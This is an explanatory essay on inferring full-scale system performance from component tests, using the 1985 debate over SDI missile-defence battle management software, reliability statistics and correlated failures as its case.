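# Inferring Full-Scale Performance from Small-Scale Tests When Components Interact

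## The missile defence that could not be tested whole

Engineers normally test each part of a large system, join the parts, and then test the whole under the conditions it will face in use. Some systems cannot be given that last test, so their builders have to estimate how the whole will perform from tests of something smaller. The estimate is risky because joined parts can behave in ways that no test of a single part shows. Computer scientists argued publicly about this risk in 1985, over the software for a proposed American defence against nuclear missiles.

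A *component test* checks one part of a system on its own, with the rest absent or simulated. In a missile defence, firing one interceptor at one target is a component test. *Integration* means joining separately built and tested parts into one working system. A missile defence has to integrate satellites, radars, interceptors and their programs, many of them from different contractors. A *full-scale test* checks the whole system at full size, under the load and conditions of real use. For a missile defence, that would need an attack by hundreds or thousands of missiles.

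### What the system was to do

President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in a televised speech on 23 March 1983, asking scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Critics nicknamed the programme "Star Wars". In 1984 the Department of Defense set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run the research. But according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study Congress ordered from its technical advisers, SDIO never adopted the goal of a leakproof shield. It wanted its first deployment mainly to make Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed.

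A defender can try to stop a long-range missile in three phases of its flight. During the *boost phase*, which lasts several minutes, the rocket motors burn, and the missile is large, fragile and easy to find by its hot exhaust. It then releases a "bus", a small steerable stage carrying about ten warheads, which sends each warhead off on a slightly different path and may also release decoys. In the *midcourse phase* the warheads and decoys coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. In the *terminal phase* they fall back into the atmosphere, where air resistance separates the light decoys from the heavy warheads, but by then the defender may have as little as 40 seconds. These figures come from *Summer Study 1985* (1985) by the Eastport Study Group, the advisory panel at the centre of the dispute. The Office of Technology Assessment counted the bus's operation as a fourth phase, lasting anywhere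 from tens of seconds to tens of minutes.

Each phase needed its own layer of sensors and weapons. Boost-phase weapons had to be in orbit, and at any given moment most of them would be out of range of the missiles. The Eastport Study Group assumed a weapon range of about 2,000 kilometres, which let one platform cover roughly 2.5 percent of the Earth's surface. If the Soviet Union launched all its missiles from one place, only about 2.5 percent of the platforms could fire at them during boost.

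*Battle management* was the computing that would track targets, assign weapons and coordinate the parts of the defence. In *coordination*, parts exchange information so that the action of one depends on the state of another. For example, two weapon platforms that see the same missile can avoid wasting a shot if each knows which target the other has chosen. The panel defined battle management as whatever dealt with coordination, and treated the sensors and weapons as accessories, like the printers and disk drives of an ordinary computer.

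The Office of Technology Assessment listed the decisions the software would have to make. Satellites would first detect the exhaust of rising missiles, and the software would open a "track file" for each, a history of its motion. When two satellites each reported an object, the software would have to decide whether they had detected the same one. It would have to choose which targets to attack first, pick an interceptor within reach, and aim well ahead of the target. An interceptor flying at 8 kilometres a second takes 250 seconds to cover 2,000 kilometres, and a warhead travels 1,750 kilometres in that time. The software would then have to send course corrections, judge whether the shot had destroyed the target, and pass the tracks of surviving targets to the computers handling the next phase. In midcourse it would also have to tell warheads from decoys, of which there might be hundreds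 of thousands.

Commanders could put the system on alert, authorise it to fire and, in some designs, choose between prepared tactics. But boost-phase interceptors had to launch within a few minutes of the first sighting, so the software would make almost every decision once the battle began.

### Why nobody could run a full-scale test

The system was meant to operate during a nuclear war, and the Office of Technology Assessment observed that its first use would probably also be its last. Most large programs become dependable over years of service, as users encounter failures and programmers fix them, but this one would have no such period.

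Smaller trials were possible, but they left out most of what made the task hard. The United States could fire a few of its own missiles from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California and try to intercept them, if it first abandoned or renegotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Such a test, held on a known date, would bear little resemblance to a surprise launch of hundreds or thousands of missiles, accompanied by attacks on the defence's satellites. Engineers could not check how well heat-sensing satellites would work through the glare of nuclear explosions without setting off such explosions, which would breach the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The Soviet Union would also choose its own decoys and countermeasures, and had good reason to hide them.

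Earlier missile defence work had faced a milder form of the same problem. Engineers tested Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s that defended a small area, by installing a test version at the Kwajalein missile range in the Pacific and firing one or two missiles at it at a time. Safeguard was never used in combat, so nobody learned how well those trials predicted its performance.

Simulation was the obvious substitute, and both the panel and SDIO wanted a great deal of it. A simulated battle can include thousands of missiles and be run many times with different tactics. But a simulation is a set of assumptions, and it is normally checked by comparing its predictions with events. The Office of Technology Assessment could not see how anyone would get real-world data on mass launches, the atmospheric effects of nuclear explosions, or an enemy's choice of countermeasures.

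### The panel and the resignation

The software had worried the government's advisers from the start. In October 1983 a study team under James C. Fletcher delivered a report on missile defence. The fifth volume covered battle management, and people in the software debate usually meant that volume when they spoke of the Fletcher report. Its first conclusion was that producing, testing and maintaining the battle management software would be far harder than any software project yet completed, civil or military. The volume sketched an ideal arrangement in which every sensor and weapon had all the information relevant to it. The authors warned that the sketch was not a design manual, and that designing the weapons first and attaching the software afterwards would be a mistake.

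Contractors produced ten studies of possible systems early in 1985. The advisory panel later complained that the contractors whose studies it had reviewed had copied the Fletcher sketch closely and ignored the warning. The presenters it heard treated battle management as an item that could be added late, for less than five percent of the total cost.

SDIO had convened this panel, the Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management, to propose a solution to the computing problem and a research programme. It had ten members, each paid $1,000 a day, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* (July 1985). One of them was David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada who had spent more than eight years working on real-time programs for military aircraft. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays with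 his letter. A scientific magazine and then the main journal of American computer scientists published the essays as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

Parnas insisted that his objections were technical. He had never opposed defence work, and he left the politics of SDI to others. He told the Los Angeles Times that the central problem was that nobody could test the programs unless the United States was under attack. Charles Seitz, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology who stayed on the panel, told the newspaper that he was not convinced that the project was feasible or that it was infeasible.

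The panel met for 17 days that summer and issued its report in December 1985 under the name Eastport Study Group. It concluded that industry could develop the necessary hardware and software technology within several years. It also called battle management the "paramount strategic defense problem" and faulted the contractors for designs that nobody could adequately test.

### Why Parnas would not trust untested software

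The essays begin with how software becomes reliable in practice. Programming, Parnas wrote, is "a trial and error craft". Programmers do not expect a program to be right the first time, and they spend at least as long testing and correcting it as writing it. Managers release it once new errors turn up slowly enough. Even after minor changes, programs for military aircraft go through ground tests and then flight tests that come close to battle conditions, but errors still appear in combat. Programmers repair them in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and programmers in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers.

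A missile defence would have neither the realistic tests nor the repairs, since the war would be over before anyone could correct a program. Parnas added several reasons why the first run would be unusually hard to get right:

- Programs that aim weapons contain assumptions about the targets. The assumptions determine how the program recognises a target, how often it takes a measurement and how it filters out noise. The enemy could make them false on the day of battle.
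- Nobody could predict which satellites, computers and communication links would still be working after the first attacks.
- The computations had strict deadlines. Programmers usually meet such deadlines by planning for the heaviest possible load, but here the attacker would determine the load.
- The system would join many sensors and weapons, most with large programs of their own, and separate teams would keep changing them after deployment.

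He then considered whether anything could take the place of testing. Better engineering methods were one candidate, and he had tried them himself. In 1977 the Navy asked him to rebuild one of its real-time programs by the best academic methods, in a project meant to take two to four years. It was still running in 1985. The methods had reduced errors and the need for testing without removing either, and they worked best when the builders had made a similar system before, which nobody had. Mathematical proof was another candidate, but the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and for SDI there was no trustworthy statement of what the program should do. (He also traced the unreliability of software to a basic difference between digital programs and the continuous systems of older engineering.)

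These arguments concern confidence. If they are right, a battle management program might still happen to work, but nobody could have good grounds for relying on it beforehand. Parnas concluded that the country would "never be able to believe, with any confidence" that it had succeeded. He made a stronger claim to the Los Angeles Times, that nobody would ever build the system. The essays support the claim about confidence much better, and that claim is serious enough for a government deciding in peacetime whether to change its nuclear strategy. The Office of Technology Assessment recorded the partial reply that Soviet planners could not be certain the defence would fail, and that their doubt might deter them even if Americans had doubts of their own.

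Other experts disagreed with Parnas outright. Frederick Brooks, who wrote a standard book on managing large software projects, told a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why existing software engineering could not produce what SDI needed. SDIO officials pointed to the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defence, which the armed forces had deployed without a complete system test. Those precedents show that governments accept systems that have not been fully tested. They are weaker evidence of whether SDI would have worked, because a missile defence would have had to handle far more objects and weapons than Aegis, with far less help from people.

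### What the two sides shared

Both sides expected errors in the software. The Eastport Study Group thought they were inevitable in a program of that size and hoped to design the system to keep working despite them. Parnas thought the important question was whether the software would work acceptably the first time it was needed, not how many errors it contained.

The Office of Technology Assessment, whose advisers on the study included Parnas and Seitz, therefore framed the issue as one of catastrophic failure. It arbitrarily defined this as a fall to 10 percent or less of expected performance, so a defence designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped no more than 1,000. In 1988 it judged that the chance of such a failure in the first real battle was large enough to take seriously. SDIO officials replied that the software problems were manageable and that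 adequate testing would be possible.

The two sides also agreed that a full-scale test was impossible. The panel wrote that there could be none "short of a war", and Parnas listed this among the features that made the software untrustworthy. They disagreed about whether tests of parts could replace a test of the whole system.

The panel's answer depended on *architecture*, meaning how a system is divided into parts and how those parts communicate and depend on each other. A central computer might direct every shot, or the satellites might be divided into small battle groups, each able to fight mostly on its own. The panel held that if the defence used battle groups, engineers could infer its full performance from tests of small pieces of it. Parnas also favoured dividing programs into small parts, and agreed that programmers could analyse each part of a well-divided program completely. He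 still expected surprises, because the parts of a real system interact under more combinations of conditions than people can fully grasp.

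## The argument for inferring the whole from independent parts

The Eastport Study Group never set out its case for testing by parts in one place, but its chapters on architecture and testing contain these steps:

1. Nobody can test the whole defence short of a war.
2. Designers must therefore choose an architecture that lets engineers infer the performance of the whole from small tests.
3. Designers can make each weapon platform, or each small battle group of platforms and sensors, able to fight without help from the rest.
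4. Engineers can test each platform or group separately.
5. The results of the platforms add up, and a malfunction in one does not cause a malfunction in another.
6. Engineers can therefore infer the performance of the full defence from the tests of its parts.

Because a full-scale test was impossible, the panel proposed to judge every architecture on testability as well as on performance and cost. It measured testability by "the confidence with which one can determine the performance of a deployed system". Most of the contractors' designs had enough sensors and weapons in the right places, but the panel still called them infeasible, partly because they required excessively sophisticated software.

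The panel was willing to have the system use more weapons if that made it easier to test. Sensors and weapons would cost far more than software, so designers would be tempted to get by with fewer weapons by writing cleverer programs. The panel urged SDIO to resist this temptation, because the country might end up with a cheaper system that did not work.

None of this shows that a testable architecture exists. The panel called its belief in one a "firm conviction" but had no finished design. Its case depended on whether platforms and battle groups could fight alone.

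### How parts of the defence could fight alone

The panel argued that the information a platform needs within milliseconds comes from nearby, because missiles move very slowly compared with radio signals and the platform has no immediate use for details of events beyond the reach of its weapons. Information from farther away can arrive later and in summary.

The panel described, as an example, a battle group of several sensor and weapon platforms, a few hundred kilometres apart, above a missile launching area. The sensors would exchange measurements of the same missiles perhaps every 10 milliseconds, because several views fix a missile's position better than one. The group would send only a condensed picture to higher command, which would combine it with those from other groups about once a second. No platform would wait for detailed orders from the top. The panel compared this to an army,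 whose commander-in-chief does not direct every soldier. It contrasted the defence with a bank, whose computers must keep one consistent record of every transaction.

Some designs could go further and let platforms use messages from elsewhere when they arrive, without depending on them. Such a platform has *functional independence*, meaning that it does its job without needing anything from another part. This makes a component test valuable, because if a platform must be able to fight when all its links are down, testing it without the rest of the system reproduces a situation that could occur in battle. The test does not cover what the platform does when messages arrive.

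The Office of Technology Assessment recorded an objection that dividing the system into independent parts might not simplify it, because parts that get no help have to do more themselves. A battle management computer without its neighbours' track files must keep more tracks of its own and may have to tell warheads from decoys unaided. Reducing the flow of data would not help much either, because the procedures for exchanging a little data reliably are about as hard to design as those for exchanging a lot. Designers would have to remove an exchange altogether to make the system much simpler.

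This objection weakens the panel's claim of simplicity more than its claim of testability. Engineers can test a complicated part alone if it works independently, although they will need more tests to cover everything it does. In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment said that a judgement had to wait for a design specific enough to test and an effective way of testing it.

### The estimate of 20 percent more shots

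Platforms that chose their targets independently would waste some shots, and the panel estimated how many for the boost phase. Under perfect coordination, no two platforms fire at the same missile while another missile escapes. If each platform instead chose targets from its own sensor data alone, the platforms would need only about 20 percent more shots to destroy the same number of missiles, according to the panel's "preliminary analysis and simulations". The panel thought simpler software and easier testing were worth the extra shots.

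The panel did not say how many missiles and platforms it had simulated, or what rule the platforms used to choose. Elsewhere in its report, the panel uses the 20 percent figure for the improvement in system performance from tight coordination, which is a different quantity. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in a footnote that the analysis and assumptions behind the claim "have not been made available".

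A simple calculation shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose that all platforms fire at once, that each picks a missile at random, and that every shot destroys its target. With *N* shots at *M* missiles, the platforms destroy a fraction of about 1 − e^(−*N*/*M*). If there are as many shots as missiles, they destroy 63 percent, whereas coordinated platforms would destroy them all. The penalty grows with the share of the attack that the defence has to stop:

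| Share of missiles destroyed | Extra shots needed without coordination |
|---|---|
| 30 percent | 19 percent |
| 50 percent | 39 percent |
| 80 percent | 101 percent |
| 90 percent | 156 percent |

Real platforms could do better than this, for example by preferring the nearest missile or by holding some shots back until they saw the results of the first ones. The panel's figure is therefore plausible for some battles. Without knowing the assumptions behind it, nobody can tell whether it also holds for an attack in which the defence has to destroy nearly every missile.

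The estimate also bears on the premise that results add up. Two interceptors that hit the same missile achieve only one kill. A test of a single platform can measure how often its shots hit, but not how many of those hits would duplicate another platform's, so the panel had to simulate many platforms firing together. Even when the platforms did not depend on one another, inferring their combined performance from one platform's results required a model of the larger battle, and that model was the part of the argument that outsiders could not inspect.

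Supporters of SDI later applied the figure more broadly than the panel had. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) that a defence with no coordination between individual weapons would need 20 percent more of them. The panel had examined only one kind of coordination in one phase of the battle, and it wanted to keep other kinds. The Heritage Foundation cited Brilliant Pebbles as an example of a decentralised design. Under this plan, thousands of small, cheap satellites, each with its own computer, would operate independently and destroy missiles by colliding with them.

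### The comparison with nuclear missiles

The panel defended its reasoning by pointing out that Americans already relied on it for their strategic offence, the country's nuclear bombers, land-based missiles and submarine missiles. Nobody had ever tested this force at full scale either, yet planners trusted it. If a missile had been on target in 16 of 20 tests, the panel wrote, planners could apply that proportion to a real attack, since one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. The panel also drew confidence from the variety of weapons, because a countermeasure that defeated one kind would leave the others.

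If the hit rate is exactly 0.8, planners should expect 800 of 1,000 missiles to hit. The standard deviation, which measures how far the result typically strays from that average, is √(1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 13. In roughly 95 percent of such attacks, between 775 and 825 missiles would hit. As the number of missiles grows from 20 to 1,000, the standard deviation falls from about 11 percent of the expected number of hits to less than 2 percent.

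But 16 hits in 20 tests are compatible with any true hit rate from about 56 to 94 percent (the exact 95 percent confidence interval). The expected number of hits from 1,000 missiles could therefore be anywhere from about 560 to 940. Only further tests can narrow the range of possible rates, however large the force is. Planners would need about 250 tests to estimate a rate near 80 percent to within five percentage points.

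The calculation also makes two assumptions that are easy to confuse. The first is that the hit rate in war equals the hit rate in tests. If it doesn't, the calculated average is wrong. For example, if the true rate in war is 60 percent, planners should expect 600 hits, and further tests under the old conditions will only make them more certain of their original, incorrect estimate.

The other assumption is *statistical independence*, which means that the failure of one missile does not change the probability that another fails. The average does not depend on this assumption, but the spread does. Suppose an unnoticed condition disables every missile on one day in five, and every missile works on the other days. Twenty tests on 20 separate days would probably give about 16 hits. But an attack takes place on a single day, so it would produce either 1,000 hits or none. The average is still 800,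 but the standard deviation is 400 instead of 13. Tests of one missile at a time cannot distinguish this force from one whose missiles fail independently.

The analogy is weakest on whether the success rate stays the same between tests and actual use. A nuclear missile usually targets a fixed point on the ground, and its makers control most of what determines whether it arrives. An interceptor's hit rate depends on decoys, tactics and attacks on satellites that the enemy chooses, partly to make the tests misleading. Even if interceptor results added up as neatly as missile results, the success rate to multiply would be far less certain.

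A concentrated attack would also leave fewer platforms to average over. The panel could not say whether the defence should have 400 heavy platforms or 40,000 light ones. With 400, only about 10 could reach missiles launched from one place while they were still in boost. This partly helps the panel's case, because a trial with 10 platforms would come close to a full-scale test of the defending side in that phase. But 10 platforms are too few to rely on averages, and the failure of one battle group could leave the launching area undefended.

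### What a clean test record proves

Some failures, such as an error that shuts down a battle group's computer at the start of an attack, ought to be much rarer than a missed shot. Most tests would never trigger such an error, so engineers need to know how much they can conclude from a series of tests with no failures.

If a system fails with probability *p* in each test, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible. The answer is close to 3/*n*:

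| Tests without a failure | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent |

These bounds show how much testing is needed if everything the panel hoped for is true: the system stays unchanged, the tests resemble real use, and each test is an independent trial.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered requirements for computers that people's lives depend on, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a figure often quoted for civil airliners. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. An observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a program run for *t* hours without failure should give it an even chance of running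 another *t* hours without failure. To give it an even chance of running another billion hours, the observer would first have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

A stronger starting belief shortens the test, but then most of the confidence comes from that belief. In one of their examples, engineers can test for only 1,000 hours and want an even chance of a million hours without failure. They essentially have to believe in the million hours before they start testing.

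Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a belief. A good record with earlier products helps only a little. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses and nothing else is known, the expected chance of another success is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 86 percent after five successes. Long debugging gives diminishing returns, because the errors that cause frequent failures show up first. After the 40th recorded failure of one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated mean time to failure. After the 130th, it was 71 times. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

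They also examined the kind of inference the Eastport panel relied on, in which engineers calculate a product's reliability from the reliability of its parts. This has worked well for mechanical and electronic equipment. It is less trustworthy for software, because engineers often take the model of how the parts fit together from the design itself. If the designers overlooked something about how control passes from one part to another, the model will omit it too, and accurate figures for every part will not reveal the omission.

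Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached similar limits using classical statistics. They considered a system required to have a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a 10-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

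Extrapolating from the debugging record does not remove the difficulty. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers removed six errors from a program. Its probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to below 0.001 after the sixth. If this trend continued indefinitely, as they assumed, the programmers would have to remove 23 errors to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

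Engineers can try to build a very reliable system from less reliable parts by having three separately written programs vote on each answer. If each program fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are statistically independent, the vote should fail only about three times in 100 million hours. But if the programs fail together once in 100,000 hours, the system would fail more than 300 times as often as the engineers expected, and a year of testing would probably not reveal the problem. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can disprove independence in systems that fail fairly often, but cannot establish it at the levels of reliability that aircraft require.

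A missile defence did not need to be as reliable as an airliner's controls. A battle would last about half an hour, and most people in the dispute would have accepted a 1 percent chance that the software failed during it. Three hundred realistic trials without failure would support that figure. Testing can also demonstrate much lower failure rates when a system acts rarely and each test is quick. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program with one input a month, which testers could check in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing to show that it met the one-in-a-billion requirement. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

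For SDI, making the tests representative was harder than running enough of them, since computers could simulate thousands of battles. Littlewood and Strigini require the test cases in every such calculation to be statistically representative of real use. Three hundred trials without a failure provide little evidence of how the system would perform against an attack unlike the ones simulated.

### How the Navy predicts Trident's performance

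The panel's analogy can be checked against how strategic offensive weapons are tested in practice. Levy (2005), a chief scientist at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, described in *The Systems Analysis, Test, and Evaluation of Strategic Systems* how the laboratory assesses the Trident II submarine missile for the US Navy. By 1966, national leaders had set requirements for how precisely evaluators must know the performance of such weapons, separately from how good the performance must be. Levy wrote that a few successful tests show only that success is possible.

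The Navy does not simply count hits and multiply. Levy called that method "shoot and score" and said that it could not meet the requirements at a reasonable cost. The laboratory learns much more from each flight:

- The Navy regularly picks missiles at random from those in service and fires them in complete tests, from the submarine to the target area. It also tests equipment without a launch on every patrol.
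- Each test missile relays the signals it receives from navigation satellites. After the flight, engineers combine them with the missile's own data to estimate individual guidance errors, such as the slow drift of a gyroscope, and use these to explain the miss.
- They then fit one physical model to all the flights together, choosing the values that make the recorded data most probable. A gyroscope's tendency to drift belongs to the missile's design and not to a particular route, so flights along different trajectories all provide evidence about the same quantity.
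- Finally they run the model for trajectories that nobody has flown. They carry the remaining uncertainty through the calculation, so that each prediction comes with a confidence interval.

Between the late 1970s and 2005, the laboratory processed more than 180 flights, about 100 of them by Trident II. Its evaluation of submarine missiles took about 220 staff-years every year.

This is good evidence that engineers can use tests of single missiles to predict performance in untested conditions, and state how sure they are. It also shows how much the panel's short example left out. Every flight tests a complete missile, and a hundred flights are far more than 20. Engineers use well-understood physics to predict how an error measured on one trajectory will grow on another. The evidence concerns the accuracy and reliability of individual missiles. Nobody has used a mass launch to check the prediction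 for a whole force, so neither the defence nor the offence that the panel compared had been tested as a whole.

The method carries over better to an interceptor's guidance than to battle management software. A gyroscope that drifts slightly on one route will drift by a similar amount on a similar route. Software lacks this continuity. Littlewood and Strigini point out that programs fail on particular, unobvious combinations of events, not because some measurable stress has risen too high. Engineers therefore have no software equivalent of drift rate to measure in small battles and project onto a large one.

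Levy thought his approach could extend to missile defence "in principle". Evaluators would have to combine tests of every subsystem with the few available tests of the joined system, then use detailed simulations of whole battles to estimate full-scale performance from the results. He did not expect simulation to fill gaps in the test data, because simulations by themselves "provide no new information".

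## What independence means and whether the parts had it

The Eastport Study Group was willing to add up test results partly because a malfunction in one missile does not usually cause a malfunction in another. But two missiles can fail together without either affecting the other, if the same thing disables both. A *common cause* is a single flaw, event or condition that makes several parts fail together. How exposed a system is to common causes depends on what its builders mean by "independent", and the word has at least four meanings:

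| Kind of independence | What it means | How the parts can still fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Functional independence | One part does its job without needing anything from another | They run the same faulty program |
| Separate design | Different teams design and build the parts without sharing their work | The teams make the same mistake |
| Freedom from shared resources and surroundings | The parts do not use the same power supply, link or computer, and do not face the same local conditions | An identical flaw in each part takes effect on the same date |
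| Statistical independence | The failure of one part does not change the probability that another fails | Only by coincidence |

Planners who add up test results need statistical independence to know how far the total could differ from the average. The other three kinds of independence are ways of trying to get it.

A thousand identical satellites that never exchanged messages would have complete functional independence if each could find a missile and shoot at it alone. But if their program misclassified the exhaust of a new rocket as a forest fire, all 1,000 would ignore the rocket. Their common enemy would need to find only one weakness to defeat them all, and a single nuclear explosion could blind many of their sensors at once.

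Parts that are functionally dependent can still fail independently. A weapon may get all its aiming data from a radar, yet a worn bearing in the radar and a leaking valve in the weapon may be unrelated. If the failures are unrelated and each part works with probability 0.9, engineers can multiply the two figures and expect the pair to work 81 percent of the time. Engineers can include a dependence in their calculations if they know about it, but they will leave out a common cause that nobody has noticed.

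### How correlation widens the range of outcomes

The *correlation* between two missiles, written *r*, measures how strongly their results go together. It is 0 if they are statistically independent and 1 if they always hit or miss together. Suppose that *N* missiles all have the same hit probability *p*, and that every pair has the same correlation. The variance of the number of hits, which is the square of the standard deviation, is then

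*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

Each missile contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance in the number of hits, plus *rp*(1 − *p*) for each of the *N* − 1 other missiles. In a large force, the correlation terms add up to more than the individual term even when the correlation *r* is weak.

For the panel's hit rate of 0.8 and 1,000 missiles, a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance by 100.9, from 160 to 16,144. The standard deviation rises from about 13 hits to about 127, while the expected number of hits stays at 800. The last column of this table gives the number of statistically independent missiles whose hit rate would be equally predictable:

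| Correlation | Standard deviation of hits | Equivalent number of independent missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 18 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 42 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 127 | 10 |
| 1 | 400 | 1 |

Adding missiles does not remove the problem, because the equivalent number of independent missiles cannot exceed 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.1, a force of 10,000 missiles is equivalent to only about 10 independent ones.

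Nor does the correlation by itself tell planners how bad the worst case is. Compare two forces of 1,000 missiles, both with an average hit rate of 80 percent and a correlation of 0.1:

- In one force, the hit rate is about 93 percent on half of all days and about 67 percent on the other half, perhaps because of the weather. An attack produces roughly 930 or 670 hits.
- In the other, a hidden flaw disables every missile on one day in 41, and the hit rate is 82 percent on the remaining days. An attack usually produces about 820 hits, but occasionally none.

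Both forces have a standard deviation of 127. Only the force with the hidden flaw can fail catastrophically, which the Office of Technology Assessment defined as falling to a tenth or less of expected performance. If engineers test one missile on each of 20 separate days, there is a 61 percent chance that none of those days is bad. If one day is bad, they will record a single extra miss that looks like any other miss.

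### The coordination that remained in the panel's design

The panel wanted less coordination than the contractors had proposed, but it kept several kinds. Central command would decide when the weapons could fire. Neighbouring sensors would combine their measurements. In midcourse, the system would choose which warheads to attack first, so that no area faced more of them than its terminal defences could handle.

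Combining measurements locally fits the panel's argument well, because engineers can test a whole battle group as one part. But the panel expected a group's membership to change as satellites moved along their orbits or broke down, so engineers would also have to test groups while members joined and left.

All the platforms depend on central control of firing. If the order to fire does not get through, none of them can fire, however well each one did in its own tests. The panel saw an advantage in this control because commanders could arm only some of the groups to match the size of an attack. Crews could also rehearse the procedure in peacetime without firing anything, though not under a real nuclear attack on the communication links.

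The midcourse priorities are a more serious exception. Setting them requires information from a large part of the battle, and the panel thought they could substantially reduce the number of warheads that got through. It conceded that this coordination was "difficult to test directly" and that engineers would have to rely on simulations. It also described the coordination as loose, meaning optional or not urgent. If platforms can carry on without the priorities, separate tests can help show how well the defence would do without them, but they cannot rule out that wrong priorities would make it do worse, for example by sending most of the interceptors after warheads headed for one area.

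Keeping even these few exchanges gives up much of the simplicity the panel wanted, because a small exchange of track data is nearly as hard to build as a large one. The Office of Technology Assessment also described jobs that need information about the whole system. If an enemy destroyed several neighbouring battle management platforms, the remaining platforms would have to reroute their messages and work out which computers could take over. Terminal defences would have the best chance if the midcourse computers passed on their tracks. Without those tracks, the terminal defences would have to find the warheads again and tell them from decoys in the last seconds of flight.

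One of the panel's proposals for tolerating errors would have added another connection between the parts. Program modules would assess each other's credibility and share their assessments, so that they could signal a malfunctioning unit to restart or signal the others to ignore it. This might keep a fault from spreading, but it would also let a faulty module discredit a healthy one, and testing the healthy module alone would not reveal that danger.

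### The exchange in *Science*

In July 1986 the journal *Science* published letters from two critics, Herbert Lin and Parnas (1986), and a reply from Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen, who had chaired the panel. The letters followed an article by the journalist M. Mitchell Waldrop about the panel's report. Lin was concerned about "deterrence as the primary goal" of the defence. The goal affects how much testing is enough, since a system meant to make an attacker unsure of success can be less trustworthy than one meant to protect cities.

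Replying in *Star Wars Software*, Cohen and Seitz (1986) accused both critics of addressing their own concerns, "each according to his own crusade", instead of the article or the report. They pointed out that the word "deterrence" appeared only three times in the report, once in a quotation from the White House and twice in reference to American offensive weapons. They wrote that the panel had dealt with technical and management matters and that proposing national policy was not its job.

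Parnas had insisted that his own objections were technical too, and the two sides had debated them publicly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1985. Bowyer (2002) reconstructed both arguments in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, a guide for teaching the case. Seitz argued that engineers understand hierarchical control well, and that a hierarchy suits the flow of information and the physical layout of the satellites. He added that it divides the software into modules, which makes a reliable system easier to build, and concluded that reliable software was possible. Parnas replied, in effect, that the choice of design made no difference if nobody could test the result. When Cohen cited the space shuttle as an example of large, complex software, Parnas answered that NASA can delay a launch until the last second, but a president cannot ask the Soviet Union to postpone a war.

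Bowyer thought Parnas's argument essentially correct, and summed up the debate as "We can't test it" against "We can build it." His summary is a fair criticism of the case for hierarchy and modules, because modules can be easy to test separately and still fail together. It is less fair to the panel's written report, which explained how engineers might test the defence. A critic of the report has to show that its platforms would not be independent enough for separate tests to show how the whole defence would perform.

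### Brilliant Pebbles

Brilliant Pebbles took functional independence further than the panel had. SDIO's earlier space weapon design, the Space-Based Interceptor, was a satellite that housed several interceptors and relied on other satellites for tracking, targeting and communications. Each of the several thousand Brilliant Pebbles interceptors would do these jobs itself, so losing any one would matter little. SDIO added Brilliant Pebbles to Phase I, the first stage of the planned defence, in January 1990. Two groups of scientific advisers, the Defense Science Board and the JASONs, judged the concept technically feasible.

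The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the test plans six months later. GAO's *Stable Design and Adequate Testing Must Precede Decision to Deploy* (1990) described the programme as "in a state of flux". Brilliant Pebbles would work alongside other weapons, sensors and a command centre, and SDIO had not decided which of these it still needed or what they would do. The weapon, sensor and communication systems were interdependent, so a new requirement for one could significantly affect the others. Most of the earlier tests and analyses covered the design without Brilliant Pebbles, so engineers might have to repeat them.

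SDIO had required real-time tests of the integrated system before the president's 1993 decision on whether to deploy Phase I. These tests would have combined simulation, prototype hardware and software, and human operators. By 1990 SDIO no longer planned to run them in time. Its officials said they could support a decision with less information, though at greater risk. GAO called a decision to deploy in 1993 premature, and recommended that Congress withhold money for full-scale development until SDIO had a stable design and had demonstrated it in integrated tests. Even the integrated tests would not have been full-scale. The government cancelled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993.

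GAO's criticism applied to the whole of Phase I, and much of it concerned a design that kept changing. It does not prove that engineers could never test autonomous interceptors adequately. Identical interceptors have one advantage for testing, because a trial of one is evidence about all the others. But thousands of copies of one program also share every error in it. If the outcomes of any two interceptors have a correlation of only 0.01, the success rate of 1,000 interceptors is as predictable as that of 91 independent ones, and the success rate of 10,000 is as predictable as that of 99.

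### Whether different vendors make different mistakes

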